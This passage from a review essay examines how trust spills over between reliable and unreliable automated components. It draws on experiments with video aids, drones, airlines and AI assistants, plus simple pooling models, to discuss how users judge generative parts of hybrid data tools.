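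Ross's personality questionnaires give one further hint that the split is real. In mixed pairs, people who were more complacent about everyday automation tended to trust both aids more, but to agree more often only with the more reliable one. But she calculated about 300 such correlations, so a few striking ones would appear by chance.

### What agreement can and cannot show

Agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance, because a person can agree with an aid without having used it. If the aids' errors were unrelated to how hard the videos were, someone who ignored both aids and got 77% of the videos right would still match the 95% aid about 73% of the time and the 75% aid about 59% of the time, because the person and the aid would often both be right. Participants agreed with the strong robot on 84% of videos and with the weak one on 78% when the two were of different design. That six-point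 difference does not prove that they relied on the robots differently. Comparing mixed pairs with matched pairs is safer, because an aid of a given reliability produces about the same amount of accidental agreement whichever aid it is paired with.

Overall agreement also doesn't separate sensible reliance from over-reliance. The 75% aid made 15 errors in 60 videos, and Ross does not report how often participants accepted those errors. Accuracy offers an indirect check. If pairing the weak aid with a strong one had led people to accept more of the weak aid's mistakes, with no change in their overall agreement with it, they would have got fewer of its videos right. Their accuracy on those videos was 76.4% when the other aid was strong and 76.8% when it was also weak, a difference of about a quarter of one video in 60. These results show no sign that pull-up in stated trust produced over-reliance.

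Agreement with the strong aid also fell slightly, by about one video in 60, and accuracy on its videos dropped from 83.5% to 82.4%. Participants lost more accuracy by under-relying on the strong aid, which happened in every group that had one, even when both aids were strong. They would have scored 95% if they had accepted all of its suggestions.

### What a perfect neighbour hides

Most later experiments cannot show whether a strong aid raises trust in a weak one (pull-up), because they do not measure how people judge the weak aid without the strong one. Suppose people would rate a weak drone at 50 out of 100 alone and at 65 beside a perfect drone, and that the perfect drone's rating would fall from 90 to 80. A researcher who compares this pair with two perfect drones would find the 10-point fall but miss the 15-point rise, because the weak drone is never tested without the perfect one.

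*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones that identified vehicles as friendly or enemy. Students could check a photograph before accepting an identification. Three drones were always right. The fourth was right 70% of the time for some students and all the time for others. Students who had a faulty drone and no information about accuracy trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often.

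Equal ratings could reflect very different amounts of pull-up. The students might have lowered their ratings of the three perfect drones to the level the faulty one deserved, which would be pull-down only, or raised their rating of the faulty drone almost to the level of the perfect ones. No group worked with the 70% drone alone, or with four 70% drones, so the design cannot separate these possibilities. The finding about checking is a little more worrying than the ratings because it concerns behaviour. A student who checks the faulty drone no more often than the others is checking it too little by comparison, whatever the cause.

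Two other drone studies add to the evidence that a less reliable drone lowers trust in reliable ones, but they too do not report whether the reliable drones raised trust in the less reliable one. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, report that participants gave perfect drones lower trust ratings, and checked identifications more often, when one of the four was inaccurate. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, had people monitor two drones while also managing a collision-avoidance aid. A less reliable drone lowered both their trust in a perfectly reliable one and their use of it.

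The smart-home experiment by Lopez and colleagues does not rule out that reliable automations raise trust in an unreliable one. Trust in the faulty living-room automation fell, but that automation always ran alongside three that worked perfectly, and trust might have fallen further without them.

If people judge each component by the group's average, adding good components should reduce pull-down but increase pull-up. If one of n components is right with probability r and the rest are always right, the average reliability is 1 − (1 − r)/n. A person who applies that average to every component will underrate each perfect one by (1 − r)/n and overrate the weak one by (1 − r)(n − 1)/n. The table shows these errors for r = 0.7.

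| Components in the group | Each perfect component underrated by | The weak component overrated by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 8 | 3.75 points | 26.25 points |

A researcher who measures only the good components would therefore see the spillover shrink and miss the growing misplaced trust in the weak one. The model is too simple to be right in detail, and Ross's participants did not fully average their trust even across two aids. She asked what happens with three or more but did not test it. The question matters for hybrid software because many products surround one generative component with many dependable ones.

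Ross's comparison may overstate how much a reliable aid raises the rating of a weaker one. She compared a 75% aid beside a 95% aid with a 75% aid beside another 75% aid. The second weak aid might have lowered the rating of the first, which would account for part of the 0.44-point difference. Her earlier test of single aids can't rule this out, because those participants watched one feed instead of two. A group with two feeds and an aid on only one of them would have been a better baseline.

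### From search robots to a data assistant

In Ross's experiment, the pair of robots that differed in appearance and algorithm most closely resembles a database paired with a language model. Only that group showed a hint of pull-up in both trust and behaviour, but neither change was significant. Comparing that group with the identical robots does not prove that similarity prevents pull-up or that difference encourages it.

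The narrower gap between the ratings seems the result most likely to carry over to hybrid systems. People who use a strong and a weak component side by side, without being told how reliable either is, may distinguish them less sharply than their records justify. A company that asks customers to rate each part of a data assistant should therefore expect the scores to differ less than the parts' error rates do. It should also look at what customers check, because Ross's results do not show that people check a component less when they rate it higher.

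The structure of the task carries over less well. Ross's two video aids worked separately, on different rooms, and users could see which aid made each suggestion. In the data assistant, the query writer's mistakes reach the user through the database, and the user may credit the figure to the database without thinking about the query. Ross's setup does not test this.

Ross's participants could also see the evidence for themselves. A person who had just watched an empty room could tell that a suggestion of "terrorist" was wrong. Participants who had just received a false alarm agreed with the same aid's next correct suggestion 80% of the time, compared with 95% after a miss. Most bad queries don't show the user such an obvious error. A user who sees fewer errors has less reason to distrust the query writer, and the database's reliability may have more influence on their trust. Pull-up would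 then be stronger than it was in the experiment, but no result here confirms this.

The aids in this experiment only made suggestions. Participants had to choose an answer for every video, and they appear to have kept looking at the videos themselves. Ross thought spillover might affect reliance more if the automation acted more independently, because people would then be less likely to work through every case. A data assistant is more independent than her aids were, since it returns a finished answer whether or not the manager opens the SQL.

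## Why would trust in one component affect trust in another?

Keller and Rice explained their gauge results by supposing that people merge several records into one. People may also group components that seem to belong together, extend their trust in a familiar party to an unfamiliar one, bring a general belief about computers to every new product, or compare components with each other. Of these explanations, only comparison predicts that a reliable database will lower trust in the component that writes queries for it.

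### Pooling

Suppose people judge each component partly by its own record and partly by the average record of the whole system. If w is the weight they give to the average, then

trust in a component = (1 − w) × its own record + w × the system average.

When w is 0, trust is fully component-specific. When w is 1, people merge all the components, as Keller and Rice proposed. The formula is only an illustration. It treats trust as a percentage, and the value of w below is invented.

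Take a product with three components that are right 99% of the time and a generative component that is right 80% of the time. The average is 94.25%. With w = 0.4, trust in the generative component is

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 94.25 = 85.7%,

and trust in each of the others is

0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 94.25 = 97.1%.

Pooling raises the user's estimate of the generative component's reliability by 5.7 points and lowers the estimate for each reliable component by 1.9. The average stays the same, so the generative component's gain equals the combined losses of the others. A user who pools this way expects 143 errors in every 1,000 generated outputs but gets 200.

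The weak component's gain grows with the number of reliable neighbours. It is 3.8 points with one, 5.7 with three and about 6.7 with seven. It cannot exceed 7.6 points, which is w times the 19-point gap in reliability.

Ross's data allow a rough estimate of w, because pooling shrinks the gap between trust in two components by the fraction w. The gap between her participants' ratings of strong and weak aids was about 45% smaller in mixed pairs than in matched ones, so w is about 0.45. This estimate has a wide margin of error and is based on stated trust, not behaviour. Shaw's uninformed students rated and checked a faulty drone about as they did three perfect ones, so their w would be close to 1.

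### When pooling is sensible

Statisticians use a rule of the same form, which they call partial pooling, to estimate many related quantities from small samples. In a simple Bayesian version, w depends on how much the user has seen:

w = k / (k + n).

Here n is the number of times she has found out whether the component was right, and k measures how similar she expects the components to be. If k is 20 and the average reliability is near 94%, she expects reliabilities to vary with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Her w should be 0.4 after 30 observations and 0.06 after 300, when the generative component's unearned gain would be less than one point.

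Pooling evidence across components is reasonable for a new user who has seen little of each. It is also reasonable when components share a maker or parts, because one cause can then make several of them good or bad. If the same language model writes the data assistant's queries and its summaries, a run of bad summaries is evidence that the queries may be bad too.

Transferring trust from one component to another is a mistake when the user knows that they work by different mechanisms. A database that has returned correct totals for years provides almost no evidence about whether a language model will choose the right table. For those two components, k should be close to zero, even if the user has checked very few queries.

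Silent errors make the mistake harder to correct through experience. If a manager has asked 300 questions but verified only ten of the answers, n is 10, so with k = 20 her w is still 0.67. She probably also rates the query writer's own record too favourably, because she has counted wrong answers that looked right as successes.

Sensible pooling reduces error across a whole collection of components, but for those furthest from the average, it can give worse estimates than their own records alone would. In a hybrid system, the generative component is likely to be one of these.

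Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) published work related to the formula in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*. They asked 32 people how much they trusted a household robot and a simulated self-driving car to do various tasks. Participants then watched the machine succeed twice or fail twice at tasks of one kind and gave new ratings. For the household robot, trust in an unseen task of the same kind ended up 0.28 points away from trust in the demonstrated task on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.78 points for a task of a different kind. Trust in the different kind of task also changed, but by less.

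One of their models places each task at a point on a map and updates trust by Bayes' rule. The similarity between two tasks is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them. It is 1 for identical tasks, about 0.37 at a distance of one unit and 0.02 at two. This model gives similar neighbours more influence, whereas the pooling formula weights all neighbours equally.

Soh and colleagues tested this model by predicting the ratings of people whose data they had held back. A version that allowed for people's initial expectations had an average error of 0.161 for the robot and 0.176 for the car, with trust scaled from 0 to 1. A model with a single trust value for each machine had average errors of 0.182 and 0.208. The improvement is modest, but it appeared in both settings. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues,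 2023) sets out in full an older equation by Lee and Moray, which predicts trust from earlier trust, performance and faults. The equation has no term for another machine, so it cannot represent spillover between machines.

The robot study also found an asymmetry that the pooling formula lacks. After people saw the car succeed at one task, their trust in it for an easier task differed by 1.25 points from their trust in it for the demonstrated task, while for a harder task the difference was 2.43 points. If users think that turning plain English into a query is harder than looking up a total, the database's successes should raise their trust in the query writer less than the formula predicts. These results concern stated trust in one machine doing several tasks, after both successes and failures. They support the idea that experience with one task affects trust in another according to how similar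 the tasks are, but they don't show that this happens between separate components.

### What people group together

Pooling requires some idea of which components to average together. People might group components by similarity, meaning that they look alike or do the same kind of work, or by functional relatedness, meaning that they work together. In the data assistant, these cues suggest different groupings. The query writer resembles the summary writer, since both use a model to produce text, but it works most directly with the database.

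Research on airline passengers suggests that neither cue is essential for pull-down. Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019), in *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, asked 400 people in the United States and India to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version the plane descends unexpectedly and the pilot admits a mistake, while in the other the pilot makes only a routine announcement. Respondents rated their trust in the pilot, four other airline employees and the same five devices as in the oxygen-mask surveys.

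Excluding the pilot's rating, the mistake lowered trust by about one standard deviation. Trust in the devices alone fell by about 1.1 standard deviations among Americans and 0.5 among Indians. In *System Wide Trust*, an earlier survey of 392 people from the same two countries, Mehta and Rice tested the opposite direction and found that faulty oxygen masks also pulled down trust in the crew. The pull-down effect therefore held in both directions between people and machines, although both surveys measured only stated trust after an imagined event.

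A seat-back video screen does not resemble a pilot and plays no part in a descent, so belonging to the same flight was apparently enough for the pilot's mistake to affect trust in the screen. Neither survey asked respondents how similar or closely related the parts of the flight seemed, so the results can't show whether those cues make the effect larger. In both countries, the pilot's mistake was more strongly linked to trust in the other four employees than to trust in the devices, which is a small hint that similarity matters. But this may be only because respondents held the co-pilot partly responsible.

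Mehta and colleagues also asked people how the scenario made them feel. After controlling for these feelings, they found almost no remaining link between the mistake and trust in the devices. Perhaps a bad feeling about the flight lowers people's opinion of everything on board, and they do not average records at all. But respondents reported their feelings and their trust in the same questionnaire, so the analysis cannot establish which caused the other. If feelings are the main route, pull-up should be weaker than pull-down, because a database that works every day arouses very little feeling.

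The group that people judge together can extend beyond one system. *Consumer Trust Ratings After an Airline Accident* (Winter, Rice and colleagues, 2015) reported that an accident at one airline reduced trust in all airlines. Rival airlines have separate crews and managers, so belonging to the same category seems to have been enough to lower trust somewhat. The inference has some basis, since airlines often fly the same models of aircraft. A person who groups by category might trust every AI product less after one chatbot's error, yet trust the database as much as before because they don't consider it AI.

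Entitativity is psychologists' term for the degree to which people see separate things as a group. Stewart and Zhang (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction*, measured it through perceived interaction (roughly, relatedness) and perceived similarity. In a pretest with 114 people, they studied a trusted computing magazine's website and the site of an unknown laptop seller. A link between the sites increased perceived interaction between the two companies but not perceived similarity. People who perceived more interaction trusted the seller more (a path coefficient of 0.21, p < 0.05), while perceived similarity had no detectable effect on trust.

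That is evidence of pull-up in stated trust, and it suggests that relatedness matters more than similarity. However, it comes from one pretest about companies rather than software components. It fits a finding cited by Lopez and colleagues that pull-down persisted among drones of different colours, shapes and sizes. If the same holds for hybrid products, a query writer that visibly hands its work to a database should gain more trust from that database than one that only shares its fonts and buttons.

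### Borrowed trust

Stewart and Zhang were testing the theory of trust transfer, which holds that a person who knows nothing about a company bases her initial trust in it on its connection with a company she already trusts. In Stewart's earlier test of the theory, *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, a link made two organizations seem more similar and more likely to have a business relationship, and both perceptions increased trust in the linked site. A picture of a building on a seller's website also increased people's stated intention to buy.

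Unlike pooling, trust transfer can happen through reputation alone, even if the person has never seen either party perform. This matters on a data assistant's first day, when users have years of experience with the database but none with the query writer.

Accounts differ on the direction of the effect. Stewart and Zhang derived two competing predictions for when the unknown site links to the trusted one. If people judge the pair by whichever site they see first, arriving from the unknown site should lower their trust in the known one. If trust passes from known parties to unknown ones, the unknown site should gain trust regardless of the order.

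*How hypertext links influence consumer perceptions to build and degrade trust online* (Stewart, 2006) reports a later experiment in which the relationship people inferred from a link raised trust in the less reputable organization and lowered trust in the more reputable one. It made no difference whether the site presented the link as an advertisement or as a link to a partner. Pooling predicts changes in both directions, while a one-way transfer from known to unknown does not. Few other results show both effects together.

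Transfer may be a special case of pooling. With no observations of a new component, n is 0 and w is 1, so the user judges it entirely by the group. The familiar component has a long record and a small w, so the user's trust in it barely changes. On this view, the transferred trust should fade as the user learns how often the new component is right. If she still trusts the query writer after watching it fail repeatedly, unfamiliarity cannot be the reason.

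### What people expect of computers

People may also trust a query writer because it is a computer, whatever else the product contains. Communication researchers call the rule of thumb that machines are more trustworthy than humans the machine heuristic. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested one form of it in *Machine Heuristic* (2019), an experiment in which 160 people made airline reservations. Participants were more likely to reveal credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. Those who already believed strongly in the heuristic were more willing than others to disclose information to the machine, but no more willing to disclose it to the human.

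In an account from Penn State, Sundar attributes this to a belief that machines do not gossip and have no unlawful designs on private information. That belief concerns motives, but the more relevant one for hybrid software is that computers are accurate and objective. People could well have learned this from calculators, cash registers and databases, for which it is true. Their experience with deterministic software would then raise their trust in a generative component. This origin is a conjecture, since the reservation experiment examined the belief's effect and not how people acquired it. Some people also believe that machines cannot make subtle judgements, which would lower their trust in generated text.

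The heuristic alone does not produce spillover, because it predicts the same trust in a query writer with or without a database next to it. It could produce spillover if users thought of it more readily when they saw a conventional component. A grid of exact figures beside a generated sentence, for example, might make the whole screen look like the work of a calculator. Unlike in pooling, the conventional component's record would not matter. To test the difference, an experimenter could place the same generated answers beside a calculator that users have seen work perfectly and beside one they have never used. Pooling predicts more trust in the first case, provided users don't already assume that the unused calculator is perfect.

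The heuristic may not be strong everywhere. Students in Lopez's smart-home study gave the automation only a middling rating after a flawless first block of trials. Setting lights is trivial, and the students were confident they could do it themselves, so the rating may partly reflect how little they needed the help.

### Contrast

After users have seen a component that is always right, one that is right 80% of the time may look worse to them than it would alone.

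Bless and Schwarz (1991), in *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, offer an account of when a related example pulls a judgement towards itself and when it pushes the judgement away. To judge something, people form a temporary mental picture of it and compare that picture with a standard. An example that comes to mind pulls the judgement towards itself if they include it in the picture. If they leave it out, it can become part of the standard and push the judgement away.

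They tested this on 32 German students with no party preference. Half first had to name politicians involved in the Barschel affair, a West German scandal that the researchers liken to Watergate. Among students who then rated politicians in general, recalling the scandal cut trust from 5.0 to 3.4 on an 11-point scale. Among those who rated three specific politicians from outside the scandal, it raised trust from 4.9 to 5.6. Each average comes from eight people. The rise was not quite significant (p < 0.08), but the difference between the scandal's effects on the two kinds of rating was (p < 0.008).

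For the data assistant, this account predicts that a user's rating will depend on how broad the question is. If she thinks of the database while rating "the product", she counts it as part of the product and her rating rises. When the question is about "the query writer", she is more likely to use the database as a standard of comparison, which lowers her rating. The students' first answers also carried over to their second. Those who had recalled the scandal and rated the three individuals first then rated politicians in general higher than the students who had not recalled it (5.5 against 4.1).

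*Reducing context effects by adding context information*, a later article by Bless, Igou and colleagues, found that both effects weakened when people had more examples in mind. Evidence from a real scandal was less favorable to the contrast account. *How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate* (von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes, 2020) used data from just before and just after a scandal broke during an election campaign. Trust in other politicians fell among the candidate's supporters who knew most about the scandal. In the airline survey, a pilot's error could also have made the autopilot look better by contrast, but trust in the autopilot and the other devices fell.

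Web links have produced both assimilation and contrast. *Contrast and Assimilation Effects On Consumers' Trust in Internet Companies* (Stewart and Malaga, 2009) found that unfamiliar companies could gain trust from appearing among links to familiar ones (pull-up). It also found that, at least among inexperienced consumers, familiar companies could gain trust from appearing among links to unfamiliar ones (upward contrast). Neither finding shows a weak component looking worse beside good ones, which is the effect that would protect users of hybrid software.

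The closest evidence from automation is the smart-home experiment, where trust in the reliable rooms rose only among students who heard a single voice. Simple learning does not easily explain the rise, because students who heard four voices went through the same trials. Use followed a similar pattern, though the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.295). Students in the single-voice group automated the reliable rooms on 34% of trials at first and 51% later, while the four-voice group stayed near 35%.

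This result does not fit Bless and Schwarz's account well. Contrast should require people to see the rooms as separate, but a shared voice should encourage them to put the rooms in one group. The shared voice may instead have made the rooms easier to compare, or the students may have learned faster about one assistant than about four. In either case, the evidence supports upward contrast in the reliable rooms. The experiment did not test whether those rooms lowered trust in the unreliable one.

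### Predictions for a generative component

Several of these processes could operate at once and partly cancel each other out. The table therefore lists an observation for each explanation that would help distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | Trust in the generative component | Trust in its reliable neighbours | Observation that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Rises, and rises further as reliable neighbours are added | Falls slightly | The rise shrinks as users learn the component's own record |
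| Grouping | Rises if users see the components as one group | Falls slightly within the group | Changing the apparent connections changes trust, with every record held constant |
| Trust transfer | Rises while the component is new to the user | Little or no change | A neighbour's reputation is enough, even if users have never seen it work |
| Machine heuristic | High from the start, even with no neighbours | High from the start | The neighbour's record makes no difference, and people who believe in the heuristic show more trust |
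| Contrast | Falls | Rises | The fall is larger when the neighbours are more reliable |

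## Do people carry trust from one AI task to the next?

People carry expectations from one AI task to the next, but the part of this effect that comes from the AI's actual performance looks small. The most direct evidence is in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). Experiments on this question compare either several tasks done by one AI or several AIs doing similar work. They do not vary the reliability of a conventional component, such as a database, so they apply to hybrid systems only by analogy.

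### One assistant, three tasks

Biswas and colleagues recruited 240 Americans to work with a simulated multipurpose AI assistant. Participants checked sentences for grammatical errors, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures, in a randomly assigned order. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

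Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either answered the question themselves or let the assistant answer for them, and then saw the correct answer next to the assistant's. Afterwards they estimated, from 0 to 100, the chance that the assistant would be right next time. They earned £2.25 plus a performance bonus of up to £3, so handing a question to a bad assistant could cost them money.

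Participants whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief 3.0 points higher in the main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one. Checking grammar and recognizing objects in a picture have little in common, so the researchers conclude that people form an overall impression of the assistant and carry it to the next task.

### Experience or optimism

Some of that carry-over probably reflects stable differences between people. Someone who expects a lot from machines will think fairly highly of the assistant both at the end of the grammar task and at the start of the travel task, even if the first opinion has no influence on the second. Such differences were large in this sample. Starting beliefs were 8.4 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. The main analysis accounts for some of these differences.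 The result also held when the researchers adjusted for AI literacy and how much people enjoy thinking, but that check did not adjust for general trust in automation.

Their appendix has two stricter tests. In one, they compared each participant only with themselves, and a belief 10 points higher after one task went with a starting belief just 0.4 points higher in the next, which is indistinguishable from zero. This estimate is probably too low, because a person who happens to start the second task with a high opinion also tends to finish it with one.

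The other test uses the assistant's actual accuracy, which participants could not influence. Each additional 10 points of accuracy in one task raised participants' starting belief for the next by 0.9 points. A participant who had just done the 90% task would therefore start about 5 points higher than one who had just done the 30% task (margin of error roughly 3 to 8). Because the task order was random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the 3-to-4-point figure. However, the assistant was always bad at grammar and always good at pictures, so the kind of task may explain some of the difference.

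Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust between tasks as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict. Participants knew the assistant was the same one and had not seen its work on the new task. It is reasonable to base initial expectations a little on its earlier record, as in the pooling model, but this becomes a problem if those expectations last.

Carried-over trust may well last, because participants learned slowly. The researchers asked each participant how one right or one wrong answer would change their estimate, and used the replies to work out how much evidence the starting belief was worth. If a participant expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen ten answers, Bayes' rule says one wrong answer should lower her estimate by 70/11, or 6.4 points. Participants changed their estimates by about half as much as the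 rule prescribes, or 3.3 points in this example.

### What participants delegated

Participants' beliefs about the assistant also predicted whether they delegated to it. Those whose belief was 10 points higher had about 20% higher odds of letting the assistant answer, which is equivalent to delegating about 55% of the time instead of 50%. Among participants with the same belief, those who were 10 points more confident in their own ability had about 14% lower odds of delegating.

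These results link beliefs and choices within a task, so the effect of one task on behaviour in the next has to be inferred. By a rough calculation, the 5-point rise in starting belief from the 30% task to the 90% one would raise delegation by only about two percentage points for someone near 50%. This suggests that stated expectations must change a lot before carry-over makes much difference to what people do.

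The design also can't show whether a strong task raises trust in a later weak one more than a weak task lowers trust in a later strong one, because it uses a single slope for both orders.

### A single ability or several

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, looked more closely at how people divide up an AI's abilities. They had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many of the 12 questions an AI, or another person, had got right. Two-thirds of them then saw the true score. The researchers chose AI models whose scores on each topic roughly matched those of the people, so both kinds of partner varied about equally across topics.

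Participants learned that their partner was better at some topics than others. But they expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's, even after seeing scores that contradicted this. After the first round with a low-scoring AI, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, although they had been underestimating it at mathematics and video games. Its disappointing scores in some topics had apparently lowered their opinion of its ability in the others.

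In the last round, participants' estimates for the different topics were still too close to the AI's overall average, so they underestimated it on topics where it was strong and overestimated it where it was weak. Pull-down and pull-up together would produce this pattern, but so would slow learning from a uniform first guess, which four sets per topic may not have been enough to correct. The study measured only estimates, since participants didn't have to decide whether to use the AI's answers.

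### Extrapolating from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied carry-over between individual questions rather than broad trivia topics. It defines a "human generalization function", the rule people use to judge how likely a model is to get one question right after seeing whether it got another right or wrong.

Survey respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw the model's response to a different question, and then estimated the likelihood for the first question again. They did not know which model it was. The survey produced 18,972 such examples, drawn from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models.

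For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's beliefs did not change. For example, people were unlikely to revise their view of a model's arithmetic after learning that it had answered a question about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore focused later rounds of the survey on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict from the text which pairs would change beliefs. Given one pair that did and one that did not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the earlier answer was right. So people generalize fairly consistently, and the content of the questions matters.

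As a result, a user can be worse off with a more capable model. In the researchers' example, one model can only do arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people would expect to be easier. Suppose a user has 100 questions in each subject. She sees that the limited model can only do arithmetic, so she gives it only those 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. The more capable model impresses her, so she gives it all 300 and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps, she is better off with the limited model.

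Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models, using BERT's predictions in place of human beliefs. For users willing to rely on a model when they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569. For users who required 99%, it came last at 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first at 0.392. The models are now outdated, and the comparison at 99% was weak even then. At that threshold, the score is close to the average doubt people would have had about the questions a model got wrong, so the gap between first and last is about one percentage point of doubt, estimated from 500 pairs of questions. The arithmetic example doesn't depend on which models are current, but these scores are weak evidence that it describes real use.

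Later work supports the idea that people extrapolate badly from an AI's performance. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux used mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its answers, and could keep making this mistake after many observations. Making the AI seem less human reduced their tendency to adopt it when they shouldn't have. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people predicted well from one task to another when a human had done both, but poorly when a language model had.

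### Mistakes on easy diagrams

If people expect an AI to find the same tasks hard that they do, a mistake on an easy task should reduce their trust in it more than a mistake on a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction with 577 Americans and an AI tool for drawing diagrams.

Participants first saw ten attempts, each with a sketch of the intended diagram, the written instruction given to the tool and the diagram it produced. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves and earning $0.50 for each success. The software drew a random price and let them use the tool at that price if they had bid at least that much, so their best strategy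 was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

More failures lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The difficulty of the failed tasks made no significant difference. People bid $0.23 after seeing failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after seeing failures on hard ones (p = 0.16). A gap of five cents, which the researchers had chosen as a meaningful amount, is unlikely given the precision of the estimate.

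Stated opinions changed a little more than the bids. People expected less from AI in general after failures on easy diagrams than after failures on hard ones, though the difference was small and significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.036). An exploratory analysis also found lower bids after five failures on easy diagrams among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. The analysis involved dozens of comparisons, and although the researchers corrected for that, the result needs to be replicated.

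Other studies have found that conspicuous mistakes do more harm. In a conference abstract, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after it made "blatant" mistakes, meaning ones that even people with little expertise confidently recognize. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier work in which people distrusted object detectors that failed on images that looked easy. The findings are consistent if the harm depends on how sure people are that they have seen a mistake. The diagram study showed participants the target every time, so a failure on a complex diagram was about as obvious as a failure on a simple one.

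A data assistant gives users no such target, so its silent errors would not be blatant even on easy questions.

### When a different AI fails

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) asked in *Algorithmic Transference* whether one AI's failure affects expectations of another. In 13 studies with 3,724 participants, people read about a mistake by an algorithm or a human official. In most of the studies, they then judged how likely a different algorithm or official was to make a similar mistake. In one, participants read that Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's care hours, then rated the chance of wrong calculations in Kentucky on a seven-point scale.

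Participants rated the second algorithm as more likely to fail than the second person (5.32 versus 4.84). The gap appeared in every study and was usually between half a point and one point, or 0.3 to 0.65 standard deviations. It also appeared among people who worked or had trained in technology. The researchers think it arises because people see algorithms as more like one another than people are, and participants did rate them that way.

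The comparison with people does not by itself measure how much the first algorithm's failure changed what participants expected of the second. No group read about an algorithm that had worked well, or about none at all, so participants might have expected more errors from the second algorithm anyway. In some of the studies, the researchers told everyone that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong, but this only partly addresses the problem.

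Their third study is more convincing. Some participants read that the states' algorithms had very little in common because different contractors had trained them. This lowered the second algorithm's expected failure from 5.28 to 4.64, about half a standard deviation, and removed the gap between algorithm and person. At least that much of the expectation seems to have depended on thinking the algorithms were alike. In another study, the gap disappeared when a human official would make the final decision. That result is harder to interpret, because participants may have believed the official would catch errors.

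All of these are stated judgements about imagined cases. The measure closest to behaviour was whether people said they would apply for benefits calculated by an algorithm. They were 0.27 to 0.55 standard deviations less willing to apply after reading about an algorithm's failure than after reading about a person's.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same difference between AI and human errors in four further experiments. They attribute it to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) examined people who used several algorithms for different tasks. According to Biswas and colleagues, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use the others, even though they were unrelated. This result is an example of pull-down, and the study resembles using a product with several parts more closely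 than the benefits studies do.

The study with the contractors is the most useful for hybrid systems. People who know that a database and a language model work differently may carry little trust from one to the other. But a user who thinks of the whole data assistant as "the AI" is like the participants who used one assistant to check grammar and then plan trips, and she may credit the AI with the database's correct totals.

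### Failures and successes compared

Research on carry-over between AI systems has mostly examined what happens after failures, so the size of positive carry-over is poorly known. The best direct comparison comes from Vafa and colleagues, whose model predicted a 46% chance that a person would change their belief about a second question after seeing a wrong answer to the first, and a 32% chance after a right one. These figures don't measure how much the belief changed. The chances also depended on the questions. A right answer to a simple question about colour had little effect on expectations about advanced chemistry, while a wrong one was more likely to change them.

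In MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology and Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux says that people overreact both to successes on hard tasks and to mistakes on easy ones. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) notes that people tend to decide that a language model either can or cannot do something, and that early signs of weakness lead them to underestimate it later.

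Reacting more strongly to failure than to success is not necessarily a bias. If the participant starts at 70% with evidence equivalent to ten answers, one wrong answer should lower her belief by 6.4 points, while one right answer should raise it by only 2.7 because she already expected it. Successes are more common, though, and ten in a row should raise her belief from 70% to 85%. If three-tenths of each change carried over to a neighbouring task, her expectations there would fall by about two points after the failure and rise by four or five after the ten successes.

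A database returns correct totals every day and rarely fails. Even if one visible error hurts trust in the AI that writes the queries more than one correct total helps it, many correct totals together could have the larger effect. Testing this would require an experiment that compares people who have watched a conventional component succeed many times with people who have watched it fail.

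## Do citations, calculations and automatic checks make generated text more believable?

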